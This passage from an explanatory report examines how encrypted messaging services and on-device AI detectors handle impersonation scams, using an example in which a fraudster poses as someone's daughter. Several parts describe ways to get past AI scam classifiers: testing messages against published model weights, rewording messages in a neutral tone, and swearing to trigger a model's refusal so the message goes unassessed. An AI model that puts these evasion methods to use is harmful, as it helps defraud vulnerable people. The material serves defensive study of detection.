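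Comparing safety numbers through a trusted channel would expose the fraud, but only because Helen would have to contact Katie. If Helen rang Katie's usual number to read out the digits, Katie would say that she had no such chat, and they would not need to compare the digits.

Fischer and colleagues used almost the same story in their study of WhatsApp's check. They asked 16 German users to imagine that a good friend, Emma, had bought a new phone with a new number and wanted credit card details. The participants added Emma as a contact and ran the check on their own phones, but the check would have given the same result if Emma had been a fraudster.

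One participant found the green symbol and the lock reassuring, while another felt a little safer but still would not have sent card numbers. A third gave the only response of the three that addresses the fraud, saying they would have called Emma first unless they had already talked that day about booking flights.

### A hijacked account and an extra device

A fraudster who tricks Katie into giving up her verification code can register her account on another phone. The app normally generates new keys during registration, so Signal alerts Helen that Katie's safety number has changed. If Helen had verified the old safety number, she would also have to approve the new one before replying. Keys protect better against this attack than against the other two.

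If a fraudster took over Katie's number, Helen would get the same safety number alert as if Katie had bought a new phone. If Helen then ran the automatic check, it would succeed, because the fraudster's key would be the current key for Katie's number. Yen says users would still need to follow up on a safety number change to detect a full takeover.

Key changes are also common. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports that Messenger, which records a key for every device, adds hundreds of thousands of new keys about every two minutes. Even at 200,000 every two minutes, that would be 144 million a day, and presumably nearly all of them are harmless.

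Suppose, using invented numbers, that Helen has 60 contacts, each of whom changes keys once every three years, and that one account in 500 is hijacked each year. She would get about 20 false alarms a year and a real warning about once every eight years, so she could easily learn to ignore the alerts. An alert followed within a day or two by a request for money is much rarer, and is a good reason to ring Katie.

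The fraudster can avoid the alert by getting Katie to scan a QR code that links an extra device to her account, as the hackers behind the fake Signal support chats did with their targets. Signal allows extra devices so that people can read their chats on a computer or tablet, and jlund (2026) announced in *More linked devices are on the table (and the Android tablet)* that users could now also link a second phone.

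Linking a device does not change the safety number, as Techlore explains, because the account keeps the key from which Signal calculates it. Several things follow from this:

- Helen gets no alert.
- If she and Katie meet and compare safety numbers, the numbers match.
- Signal's log should show nothing unusual, since linking is not among the events that Yen lists as producing an entry.
- Katie's phone carries on working, and its check of her own key should succeed.

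Signal lets the owner copy all chats and the last 45 days of media to a newly linked device. If Katie agrees to this while scanning the code, then besides being able to write as her, the fraudster gets her past conversations and probably her recent voice notes.

Katie can discover the extra device by checking the list of linked devices in her settings. Signal allows up to five. It unlinks a device after 45 days without use, but a fraudster who keeps reading the chats would not reach that limit. Helen can't see the list, so she depends on Katie to check it.

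WhatsApp differs in that each device has its own keys. It recommends refreshing the security code after a contact adds or removes a device, so a careful user might see a change. But WhatsApp's 2023 log design records only the main phone's key, so an automatic check based on that design would miss the extra device. WhatsApp's notice that a chat is encrypted would still be accurate because, as Notebookcheck points out, it describes the encryption and not who is reading the messages.

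Apple's feature comes closest to covering this attack. According to 9to5Mac, it can alert users when someone has added an unrecognised device to an iMessage account. But users have to turn it on, and the person who sees the alert still has to decide whether the device is a fraudster's or the account owner's new laptop.

### How many people compare keys

Few people seem to make these comparisons. Fischer and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which most users did not know about manual key checks or could not manage them. In other experiments, explanatory text or a clearer design got more people to complete the check, but participants still did not understand well why it mattered. Adam Boynton of the software company Jamf, quoted in TechFinitive's *Signal adds automatic key verification to help prevent Person-in-the-Middle attacks*, said "hardly anyone ever used" Signal's safety numbers,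 but this is an industry opinion, not a measurement.

Many WhatsApp users could not have noticed a key change. In the version that Fischer and colleagues examined, WhatsApp showed no notice unless the user had turned on security notifications in the settings. The study's participants were also unsure how often to repeat the automatic check, and one wondered whether it was necessary before every message.

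Some participants wrongly thought the check had switched encryption on and that their earlier messages had been unprotected, so they felt less secure than before. Eight of the 16 participants were friends or relatives of the researchers, and the sample is too small to show how common such mistakes are.

Fischer and colleagues cite an argument by Wu and colleagues that most people can reasonably skip checking keys manually, because interception is so unlikely and checking is so much trouble. They add that the checks protect even people who never use them, because an operator who might be caught has a reason to behave honestly. The checks do not deter a fraudster who does not tamper with the keys.

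When asked about the check, one participant imagined a thief moving a stolen SIM card to another phone and said, "In the end I still don't know who is holding the phone."

### Reading a code aloud

Some encrypted calling systems display a short code on both phones and ask the callers to read it to each other. If someone is intercepting the call, the codes differ. With a 16-bit code, usually shown as two words, an interceptor has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting a match by luck. But the interceptor could replace the spoken code with the one the listener expects, so the method depends on the callers recognising each other's voices.

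In *Wiretapping via Mimicry* (2014), Shirvanian and Saxena tested whether software could defeat this check. One method converted an attacker's voice into the victim's after training on less than three minutes of speech. The other cut words out of real recordings of the victim and rearranged them into a new code. Thirty participants listened to a few sentences from a speaker, then judged whether the same person was reading a code.

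| Recording of the code | Accepted as the same speaker |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 55% |
| Different person | 18% |
| Converted voice | 51% |
| Rearranged real words | 78% |

The researchers counted half of the "maybe" answers as acceptances. Participants could usually tell when a completely different person was speaking, but they accepted the converted voice almost as often as the genuine one, and the rearranged recordings much more often. Their poor score on genuine recordings, which had different background noise, suggests that a few spoken digits are not enough to recognise a speaker. The participants heard only one or two examples of each attack, and 72% of them were not native English speakers.

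A larger experiment the next year was closer to a real call. In *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2015), 128 people called an automated system from a web browser and judged both the code and the voice. They missed between 25% and 50% of attacks and accepted about 75% of genuine calls. Doubling the code from two words to four should have made a chance match 65,536 times less likely, but participants made so many more mistakes comparing the longer codes that security got worse.

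Saxena's research group, the SPIES Lab, designed software that transcribes the spoken code and compares it automatically. This prevents errors in matching the words, but the listener still has to decide whose voice it is.

*Exchanging Keys with Authentication and Identity Protection for Secure Voice Communication* (2022) used Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks on security protocols, and found that comparing spoken codes kept the call secret, assuming the callers could reliably identify each other by voice. Voice cloning doesn't invalidate the mathematics, but it makes that assumption much less safe. Software can now clone a voice from seconds of speech instead of minutes, and listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues usually accepted the cloned voice.

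A fraudster making a live cloned call to Helen has an easier task than Shirvanian and Saxena's attacker. The fraudster doesn't need to intercept anything or alter the code, because the fraudster's phone is at the other end of the call and displays the same code as Helen's. The fraudster reads it out in Katie's voice. The encryption is sound, and the matching codes give Helen another reason to trust the caller.

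A more promising approach is to authenticate the caller's phone instead of the voice. *CallShield* (2026) proposes authenticating calls with a watermark in the audio, and considers attackers who falsify the caller's number and play synthetic speech imitating a personal contact. Both people's phones would need the system. If Katie's phone had registered with Helen's beforehand, a call from a fraudster's new account should fail the check however good the voice clone was, but a call from Katie's phone would pass even if someone else was using it.

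## What the messaging service can do without reading messages

Helen can't tell from a matching key who is writing to her, but the company that delivers the message knows a fair amount about the account that sent it. WhatsApp can see how old the account is, how quickly it contacts new people and how many users have reported it. Large services already use such records to ban millions of accounts, so a newer defence is worth adding only if it catches frauds that these measures miss.

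### What an account's behaviour reveals

WhatsApp looks for abuse when someone registers an account, while the account is sending messages, and when other people report or block it, according to a company statement quoted in Money9's *WhatsApp bans 20 lakh Indian accounts* (2021). Analysts review the doubtful cases.

Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed 13 providers of online services, including WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. Nine used metadata to find abuse, and all of them looked at the internet address, the account name and the rate of activity, such as messages sent per minute. Eight also used the account's age and earlier reports against it, seven used its profile picture, and five used the network of people it was in contact with.

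Pfefferkorn counts a profile picture as metadata, although the same picture sent in a chat would be content. A service can therefore compare profile pictures with a police logo without decrypting anything.

WhatsApp began doing this in India during a campaign against "digital arrest" scams, in which fraudsters pose as police or court officials and threaten to arrest people who don't pay. Bar and Bench's *WhatsApp banned 9,400 accounts used for digital arrest scams in 2026* describes the company's submission to the Supreme Court. Many of the accounts had display names such as "Delhi Police" and "CBI", India's federal investigation agency.

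Government agencies flagged about 3,800 accounts, and WhatsApp searched for others that shared media or infrastructure with them. It banned over 9,400 accounts in 12 weeks, including at least 5,600 that the agencies had not flagged. The company also trained a language model to spot new scam patterns. Bar and Bench does not explain how WhatsApp recognised shared media in encrypted chats, but WhatsApp can read profile pictures and material from user reports.

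### Mass scams and single messages

A scam centre has to approach thousands of people to find a few who will pay. Its accounts tend to be new and used mostly to message strangers, some of whom block or report them. The messaging service can see this pattern without reading the messages.

A fraudster who hijacks a father's account and writes only to his son leaves the service much less to detect. The account is old, the two have been in contact for years, and a few messages a day are normal. The only unusual event may be a new device on the account. WhatsApp has introduced warnings about suspicious device-linking requests, according to ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026). These warnings could stop some hijackings before the fraudster writes to anyone.

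Once the device is linked, the service has to distinguish the fraudster from people who have linked a new laptop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 million accounts link a device on a given day and that fraudsters make 3,000 of those links. A rule that flagged every link would raise 999 false alarms for each hijacking. If the rule also required the account to message 50 contacts within an hour, it would raise far fewer false alarms and still catch fraudsters who message the whole address book, but it would miss one who writes only to the son.

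In the broken-phone story, Helen wrote to the new WhatsApp number first, so the fraudster's account sent no unsolicited message. WhatsApp might notice if many unconnected people suddenly wrote to a day-old account, but a fraudster who gets only one or two replies looks like anyone with a new number. Meta said in *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) that it was exploring a warning for users who start a chat with someone outside their contacts.

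Meta also described how a Cambodian scam centre divided its work among services. The scammers used ChatGPT to write an opening text with a link to a WhatsApp chat, moved the target to Telegram, set tasks on TikTok and finally asked for cryptocurrency, so each company saw only part of the fraud.

WhatsApp can see that one account called another, but the metadata for a live call is the same whether the caller uses a real voice or a cloned one.

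### How a service checks a reported message

When Helen reports a chat, the service has no readable copy of its own to compare with hers, so it needs some other way to know that she has not invented or altered the message. Facebook built the first system for this, called message franking. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, set out the general method:

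1. The sender's phone picks a random key and uses it to compute a commitment, a short code that is tied to one message but reveals nothing about it. The phone encrypts the message and the random key for Helen and attaches the commitment where the server can see it.
2. The server computes a tag from the commitment and the sender's identity, using a secret key that only the server holds. It forwards everything to Helen.
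3. Helen's phone decrypts the message and checks that it fits the commitment. If it doesn't, the phone rejects the message.
4. If Helen reports the message, her phone sends the service the text, the random key, the commitment and the tag.
5. The service checks the tag to confirm that this commitment came from the accused account, then checks that the reported text fits the commitment.

The commitment is c = Com(k, m) for a message m and random key k, and the tag is t = MAC(K, sender, c), where K is the server's secret key. Helen can't change £38 to £3,800 in her report, because she would need a second message that fits the same c. This protection against false reports is called receiver binding. Step 3 provides sender binding, which prevents a fraudster from showing Helen a message she can't report.

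Facebook's first design did not achieve sender binding. *SoK: Content Moderation Schemes in End-to-End Encrypted Systems* (2022) describes an attack that made reports of an attachment fail. This weakness would affect reports of cloned voice notes if an app sent them as attachments, but Namavari and Ristenpart point to later protocols with strong proofs of security.

A person reporting a chat can still mislead moderators by leaving messages out. Someone could report "Send £500 by five o'clock" without the earlier message in which they agreed to buy a bicycle. Namavari and Ristenpart propose that the server keep four counters for each two-person chat, recording how many messages each person has sent and received. The server stamps the current counts on every message. If a report contains the seventh and tenth messages one person received, the moderator can see that the two in between are missing.

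Franking reduces the sender's privacy. Ordinarily, a recipient of an encrypted message can't prove to outsiders who wrote it, so the sender can deny having written it. According to *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (2023), franking removes this deniability towards the moderator, but not towards third parties who lack the moderator's key. *Outside Looking In* (2022) explains that franking doesn't break the encryption, since one of the two participants chooses to reveal the message. Not every encrypted service offers franking.

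The larger limit of franking against impersonation is that it identifies an account, not a person. If a fraudster hijacked Katie's account and asked Helen for money, Helen's report would correctly show that the request came from Katie's account. The moderator would still have to work out that Katie didn't write it, and a ban would lock her out along with the fraudster. Franking also doesn't show whether a voice note is synthetic. And Helen has to become suspicious before she reports anything, so her report is more likely to protect the next victim than to save her own money.

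### Which methods providers find most useful

Pfefferkorn's survey dates from April to June 2021, before cheap voice cloning, but it compares reports, metadata and content scanning across several services. All 13 providers accepted abuse reports. For nine of the 12 kinds of abuse in the survey, including phishing and malware, user reports were the providers' most common choice for the best detection method. Spam produced a three-way tie, and metadata was not the sole top choice for any category.

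The result was different among the nine providers that also scanned content automatically. They ranked scanning first for phishing and malware, and metadata first for bots. The list did not include impersonation fraud, but phishing is probably the closest category. Encryption therefore seems to deprive services of a tool that other providers value against this kind of abuse, though services can still do a good deal without it.

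Thirteen answers are too few for firm conclusions. Pfefferkorn recruited many of the respondents through existing contacts, and they described their own companies' practices. The survey also did not define "most useful". WhatsApp's Indian campaign provides more recent information about the methods, but no comparable ranking.

### What the ban figures leave out

WhatsApp bans "tens of millions of accounts per month", according to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*, often without a recent user report. Meta also counted 6.8 million bans of accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. India requires monthly figures:

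| Accounts with Indian numbers | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Over 9.8 million | 5,470,958 |
| Banned before any user report | About 1.98 million | About 1.35 million |
| Share banned before any report | About 20% | About 25% |

The first column comes from The Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp Bans Over 98 Lakh Accounts In India In June* (2025), and the second comes from Republic World's *WhatsApp's Crackdown Intensifies*.

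WhatsApp banned about 44% fewer accounts in April 2026 than in June 2025. Fraudsters may have opened fewer accounts, WhatsApp may have caught a smaller share of them, or the policy may have changed. The totals also include bans for spam, bulk messaging and other violations. The April total was more than 500 times the number of accounts banned in the 12-week campaign against digital arrest scams, so the totals are almost useless as a measure of impersonation.

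The number of bans also does not show how much fraud was prevented. Meta says it removed scam-centre accounts before the centres could use them, but nobody knows how many victims each account would have found or how soon the centre replaced it. Chris Hauk of Pixel Privacy, quoted by Information Security Buzz, said it was impossible to know whether the 6.8 million bans reduced the number of scam accounts even slightly.

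Making replacement accounts harder to get may do more. Dunya News' *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (November 2026) reported that Meta had closed accounts on deactivated or recycled phone numbers at the request of Pakistan's telecoms regulator.

The speed of a ban matters too. An Indian government committee noted that fraudulent calls often come within hours of a SIM card's activation, and told phone companies to block suspicious cards within two to three hours. The number of bans does not show whether WhatsApp closed an account before or after its first victim paid. The time from registration to ban and the number of people each account had reached by then would be more informative.

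In August 2026 WhatsApp locked users in India and elsewhere out of the app for 24-hour reviews, then acknowledged that its automated systems had wrongly flagged some of them. It did not disclose how many, according to Qatar Living's *WhatsApp Confirms Mistaken Account Bans as Users Report Sudden Restrictions* (2026). WhatsApp has more than 3 billion monthly users, so wrongly flagging one in 10,000 each month would affect more than 300,000 people. That limits how aggressively it can act on weak evidence, such as a single new device.

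### Signal's labels and second confirmation

Signal holds less data about its users than WhatsApp does, so it relies more on their judgement. In May 2026, after the fake support chats described earlier, it added new warnings to the app. Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings* describes a "Name not verified" notice that reminds users that anyone can choose any profile name. People who accept a message request now see a second screen, with advice to accept only contacts they trust and a reminder that Signal will never ask for their codes, PINs or recovery keys.

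Signal says a fake support account also shows "No groups in common". The real Signal chat only announces new features. Users can't reply in it, and a line at the bottom identifies it as the only official chat, according to Signal's *Staying Safe from Phishing Scams and Impersonation*. An account that answers questions as Signal support is therefore fake.

These differences are clear when someone poses as Signal, the main target of the changes, but less clear when someone poses as Katie. If Katie really had a new number, her account would also carry an unverified name and would share no groups with Helen until someone added it to the family chat, so Helen would see the same notices for her daughter as for the fraudster. A fraudster using a hijacked account writes in a chat that Helen accepted long ago, so she has no new request to confirm. A live call in a cloned voice from that account would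 also come from a contact she had already accepted.

Signal has not published any measurement of whether the changes reduced fraud. On 29 May, Malwarebytes' *Signal users targeted in backup-stealing phishing attacks* (2026) described a new campaign to steal recovery keys in which the fake support account carried the "Name not verified" label. The label did not end the attacks, but it may have warned off an unknown number of recipients. Signal may struggle to measure this because, as it told CyberInsider, it learns about such incidents largely from affected users.

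### Legal duties in Singapore

A messaging service can filter or hide sender names without access to the messages. Singapore's government agencies have sent SMS messages under the protected name "gov.sg" since July 2024, but the protection did not cover the internet messages that iMessage and Google Messages display alongside SMS. Fintech News Singapore reports that on 24 November 2025 the police gave Apple and Google six days to block or filter names imitating "gov.sg" or government agencies. The companies also had to hide unknown senders' profile names or show them less prominently than the phone number, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google*.

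Broader rules followed in the Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026), issued on 17 August. The code covers WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, iMessage, FaceTime, Google Messages and Google Meet, but not Signal. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice*, the services had until 30 September 2026 to stop accounts from imitating the government and have until 31 January 2027 for the other measures. Several of these bear on the attacks on Helen:

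- **Account details.** Services must show information about unknown accounts, including their age and country where applicable. A broken phone might explain why Katie's account is a day old, but not why someone registered it abroad.
- **New devices.** Services must get the account holder's consent before allowing a login from an unfamiliar device. This helps if Katie understands the request, but the hackers on Signal got their victims to approve the link themselves.
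- **Reports.** Services must assess reports and act on them within 24 hours. Helen's fraudster wanted the money by five o'clock.

The code also requires services to take "all reasonable steps" to detect images and audio that impersonate verified public figures or businesses. It does not specify how an encrypted service should do this in private chats.

In an earlier order, in September 2025, Singapore told Meta to act against fake Facebook accounts of certain officials. Police then saw fewer scams using those officials, but the scammers switched to people the order did not cover, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta* (2026). A service can reserve official names such as "gov.sg" for the government, but not personal names such as "Katie", the name of Helen's daughter.

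## Scam warnings that run on the phone

Helen's phone must decrypt each message before showing it to her, so software on the phone can check messages for fraud even though WhatsApp's servers can't read them. WhatsApp began releasing such a feature, Scam Alert, on 8 December 2026. Bell (2026) reports in *WhatsApp adds 'Scam Alert' feature that can flag fraudulent messages* that it relies on an on-device model. Google launched similar warnings for texts and phone calls in 2025.

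### How Scam Alert works

Scam Alert is off until the user turns it on in the account settings. The app then downloads a machine-learning model that examines incoming messages from people outside the user's contacts. According to Meta, the model uses a message's wording and the structure of the conversation to estimate how likely the message is to be a scam. Meta trained the model on patterns in chats that users had reported.

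Only the recipient sees a warning. In the beta version, it was a banner in the chat, according to Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp is testing a new warning for scam messages* (2026). In the public version, WhatsApp also pauses the chat and shows where the sender appears to be messaging from and which groups the two people share, as Williams describes in *WhatsApp rolls out optional on-device Scam Alert to flag suspected scams* (2026). The recipient can block and report the sender, continue the chat, or mark it as trusted, which stops Scam Alert from ever flagging it again.

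Meta says the phone does not send message content to WhatsApp, or report that it found a scam, unless the user chooses to. Someone who marks a chat as trusted can send WhatsApp the last five messages they received, to help improve the model. Many of these messages will come from innocent people whom the model wrongly flagged, and those people have no say in whether their messages are shared.

The beta began in August 2026 and reached Android testers late that month, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026). The public release starts in "countries where English is widely spoken", but Williams notes that WhatsApp has not listed them or said which kinds of device the release covers. More languages will follow in 2027. German users will have to wait until then at the earliest, according to Hüber's *Scam Alert*.

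### How Meta limits misuse of the model

A model that looks for scams could be replaced by one that looks for something else, and a company under pressure might send the replacement to just one person. Meta describes a delivery system meant to make this detectable:

1. Meta computes a fingerprint (a hash) of each file in a new version of the model. Any change to a file changes its fingerprint.
2. Cloudflare, which also audits Signal's log of encryption keys, signs the list of fingerprints with a key that Meta does not hold. The signed record goes into a public ledger that, like Signal's log, accepts only additions.
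3. Helen's phone requests the model through a relay. The relay sees her internet address but cannot read the request, while Meta's server can read the request but sees only the relay's address.
4. The phone checks the signature, the ledger entry and the fingerprints. If any check fails, it does not load the model.

Meta would have to publish a model that searched for political messages before it could give that model to Helen, and Meta would not know which download request was hers. Meta also tests experimental versions on some users, but each phone assigns itself to a test group at random. Meta can enlarge a group but cannot shrink it to target one person.

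The ledger has a limit similar to that of Signal's log. Cloudflare's signature shows that a version is on the public record, but not that it looks only for scams. Meta therefore publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that researchers can test the model on their own messages. Users can also open a log of the model's decisions and the version that made them, according to SecurityWeek's *WhatsApp Unveils New Scam Alert Feature*.

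Publishing the weights also helps fraudsters, who can download them. Someone could write twenty versions of the broken-phone story, run them through the model at home and send Helen one that it doesn't flag. Keeping the weights secret would make this slower, but users would have to trust Meta's account of what the model flags.

### What WhatsApp learns from the warnings

WhatsApp collects counts of how many warnings appeared and how many users then trusted the sender or blocked and reported them. Each phone adds up its own counts and sends them, encrypted and without an identifier, to isolated hardware that Meta says its engineers cannot look inside. That hardware combines the counts from many phones, discards results from groups that are too small, and adds random noise before WhatsApp gets the totals. For example, if 12,480 people blocked a flagged sender, WhatsApp might see 12,493.

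The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the totals can reveal about one person. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in whether they include Helen. A noisy calculation M has this property if, for every set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, any published total is almost as likely without Helen's data as with it. For example, if ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, her data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

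The counts protect privacy well but measure accuracy poorly. The user-action counts show the share of warnings that users reject, although Meta calls them essential for measuring the false positive rate. To calculate that rate, WhatsApp would also need to know how many genuine messages the model examined, which neither kind of count includes.

Users can also be wrong. If the fraudster convinces Helen that he is Katie, she will mark the chat as trusted, and WhatsApp will count a correct warning as a mistake. Neither count includes scams that the model misses.

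### Accuracy and outside review

Meta has published no accuracy figures or detection rates for Scam Alert, as KBY Technologies' *WhatsApp Scam Alert* points out. Hüber reports that WhatsApp acknowledges some harmless chats will trigger warnings, but gives no estimate of how many.

Outside researchers have examined the system through Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Before the beta, some received an early copy of the app to check that no message content left the phone. Machine-learning specialists received the model's weights to check that it looked only for scams. Meta describes these tasks but not their findings. Neither check would show how many scams the model catches.

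### Google's warnings for texts and calls

Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* announced two separate tools. One, in the Google Messages app, uses a model on the phone to check SMS, MMS and RCS messages throughout a conversation, because many scams begin with harmless-looking messages. Like Scam Alert, it skips chats with contacts, but it is on by default, so it also protects people who never open their settings. The first release covered English in the US, the UK and Canada.

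If Helen has an Android phone, this tool could have warned her before she opened WhatsApp. The fraudster's first message was an SMS from an unknown number asking her to continue in another app, and Google lists pressure to switch apps among the tactics it has seen in scam texts.

The tool for phone calls analyses the conversation as it happens. If a caller asks for gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning. Google offered it first on Pixel phones in the US. It is off by default, beeps during the call so that both people know it is running, and never runs on calls with contacts. Google says it does not store or transmit the audio or a transcript. Google also says the tool looks for scam patterns in the conversation, but does not mention testing whether the voice is synthetic. The tool is part of Google's Phone app, so it would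 not have covered a WhatsApp call.

Google may extend the message warnings to encrypted apps. nextpit describes code in a Pixel 10 software update that refers to alerts about likely scams "in notifications of chat messages from supported apps." The apps seem to include WhatsApp, Signal, Messenger and Instagram, but Google had not released the feature when nextpit reported on it. If the feature works from notifications, as that wording suggests, it will be able to check only the text they contain. A notification for a voice note normally doesn't include what the speaker said.

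Meta's Messenger checks messages from unknown accounts on the phone and flags suspicious ones, which the user can then agree to send to an AI system in the cloud for further review, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta boosts scam protection on WhatsApp and Messenger* (2025). A cloud system can use a much larger model than a phone can, but the user has to reveal the messages to Meta.

### How well models recognise scam texts

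In the largest test, *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu and Butler, 2026) used scams that people had posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. The researchers extracted the text from screenshots and combined messages from the same conversation, which gave them 175,430 exchanges. They asked four language models only whether the text looked like a scam. For genuine messages, they used a collection of more than 230,000 harmless chat messages from Amazon's Alexa project.

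LLaMA 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of scams and wrongly flagging 0.5% of genuine messages. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of scams. Mistral Fraud's developers had trained it specifically to detect fraud, but it flagged 60.2% of genuine messages, which would make it useless in practice.

Lu and Butler conclude that none of the four models is good enough to deploy, because commercial spam filters typically keep the rates of false positives and missed scams both below 1%. LLaMA 3.3 met that standard for false positives but not for missed scams. It is also far too big for a phone, at 120 GB.

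The models did well on messages about parcels and road tolls, which tend to follow a template. They did worst on "wrong number" scams, which begin with a friendly message supposedly meant for someone else, and also did poorly on romance scams. GPT-5's service rejected 6,149 of the scam exchanges without assessing them because of profanity and similar content, so a fraudster might avoid assessment by swearing.

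The results may differ somewhat for chats like Helen's. Posing as a relative is not one of the study's eight scam types. The Alexa chats are general conversation, but real messages from unknown numbers include some from delivery drivers and letting agents, who have good reason to mention money. The 0.5% figure is therefore probably too low. The Reddit scams also include only those that someone had already recognised as suspicious.

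A model that runs on a phone has to be much smaller. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained several small models on transcripts of 571 Korean phone scams in which the caller posed as a prosecutor. They split the calls into partial conversations and added an equal number of genuine ones, in which a police officer summons someone. Each model had to decide whether a conversation was a scam, predict the caller's next line and explain the caller's purpose.

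| Model | Parameters | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Genuine conversations flagged | Scams missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 55% | 91% | about 12% | about 4% |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 2.4 billion | 58% | 94% | about 12% | about 2% |
| Midm 2.0 Mini | about 2 billion | 48% | 74% | about 6% | about 46% |
| EEVE Korean | 10.8 billion | 71% | 98% | about 2% | about 2% |

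The last two columns are double the published error figures because those figures appear to be shares of all the test conversations, half of which were genuine. One untrained model, for instance, had an accuracy of 0.50, a false positive figure of 0.50 and no missed scams, which is what a model would get by calling every conversation a scam.

Training clearly helped, since the best model beat an untrained version of GPT-4o, which scored 90%. At four bits per parameter, the 2.4-billion-parameter model would take up a little over 1 GB, which a modern phone can handle. The 10.8-billion-parameter model, the most accurate, would need more than 5 GB, which is a tight fit for most phones. The two models that scored 91% and 94% wrongly flagged roughly one genuine conversation in eight.

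That rate would probably be lower for everyday chats, which sound less like a scam than a real police summons does. But the models were tested on the same type of fraud they were trained on, so they could be much less accurate on a different type, such as a story about an injured cyclist.

A request for money may be suspicious mainly because of the messages that came before it. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a system that summarises a chat after three messages and updates the summary every five messages, or every two if the threat seems high. It tracks who the sender claims to be and whether the details stay consistent. The system classified 97.8% of 278 test conversations correctly, but it used a model with 671 billion parameters, which needs a powerful server, so the result doesn't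 show that the method would work on a phone.

Fraudsters can also adapt by rewording their messages. In *Scam Shield*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite scam messages in a neutral, professional tone, without urgent language or odd payment demands. They describe how such changes, or even replacing "urgent" with "important", can mislead language models. Training a model on rewritten scams made it better at catching them.

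A family-emergency scam is harder to disguise in this way than a fake job offer, because the fraudster needs Helen to pay by five o'clock without ringing her husband. A message without the deadline or the demand for secrecy would be less likely to fool a careful parent.

### How often a warning would be right

A detector with a low false positive rate can still give mostly false warnings if scams are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of genuine chats. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 chats.

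| | 2% of chats are scams | 0.1% of chats are scams |
|---|---|---|
| Scam chats | 2,000 | 100 |
| Scams flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Genuine chats | 98,000 | 99,900 |
| Genuine chats flagged | 980 | 999 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 65% | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. The number of false warnings hardly changes, but the second column has far fewer scams to find. For half the warnings in the second column to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

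With LLaMA 3.3's error rates from the Reddit study, about 79% of warnings would be right in the first case and 16% in the second. With the approximate rates for the 2.4-billion-parameter model in *SCRIPTMIND*, fewer than 1% would be right in the second case.

This is a good reason to check only messages from non-contacts, among whom scammers are much more common. Suppose fraudsters had hijacked one in 10,000 chats between people who know each other. In every 100,000 of these chats, the same detector would flag nine hijacked ones and 1,000 genuine ones, so more than 99% of its warnings about friends and relatives would be wrong.

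A warning that is usually wrong may still be useful if it interrupts people rarely and briefly. At the 1% rate, someone who gets ten new chats a month from unknown numbers would see about one false warning a year and could dismiss it in seconds. But if 0.1% of those chats were scams, the same person would see a correct warning only about once every nine years, and might by then have learned to dismiss every warning.

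The 1% in this example applies to whole chats. A model that checks each message has more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine messages, and its errors were independent, a genuine chat of 20 messages would have an 18% chance of triggering at least one warning.

### Whether warnings change what people do

A correct warning helps Helen only if she acts on it. Kim and colleagues tested warnings on 98 people who listened to a simulated call from a fake prosecutor while reading along. One group got no warnings, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw predictions of the caller's next lines throughout the call. Participants rated their suspicion at five stages.

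The groups did not differ significantly in the first three stages. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.23 without a warning, 6.00 with the single warning and 6.27 with the predictions. At the last stage, the averages were 4.43, 5.63 and 5.73. Warnings seem to have kept people suspicious, but the predictions added little to the single warning. The gap of 0.27 between those two groups when the caller asked for financial information is smaller than its likely sampling error.

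The researchers had told participants beforehand that the caller might be a scammer, and nobody had money at stake. People who are suspicious may also still pay. The ViKing trial of automated phone calls did measure behaviour, and participants given stronger warnings disclosed less, but the warnings came before the call rather than during it.

Warnings may also fail to reach the people who most need them. Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, tested an assistant that predicts what a scammer would say next, so that users can compare the prediction with the actual message. They report that it made people better at identifying scams, especially fake jobs, but that those most at risk were often the least receptive to help from AI. An optional feature such as Scam Alert depends on people wanting that help.

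The evidence from the other user studies is weaker. In surveys by Adnan and colleagues, participants reported more confidence and more trust in AI scam detection after seeing the system. The surveys had no comparison group, and greater confidence does not necessarily help someone who is about to be deceived. Google says its research and a survey of beta users indicate that call alerts have helped people avoid scams, but it gives no numbers.

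Fraudsters can also persuade a victim to ignore the warning. Kim and colleagues note that a fake prosecutor can answer an alert by producing forged court documents. Helen's fraudster could write, "WhatsApp might flag this because it's a new number, just press trust." If Helen pressed it, Scam Alert would not warn her when the request for money arrived.

### The three attacks

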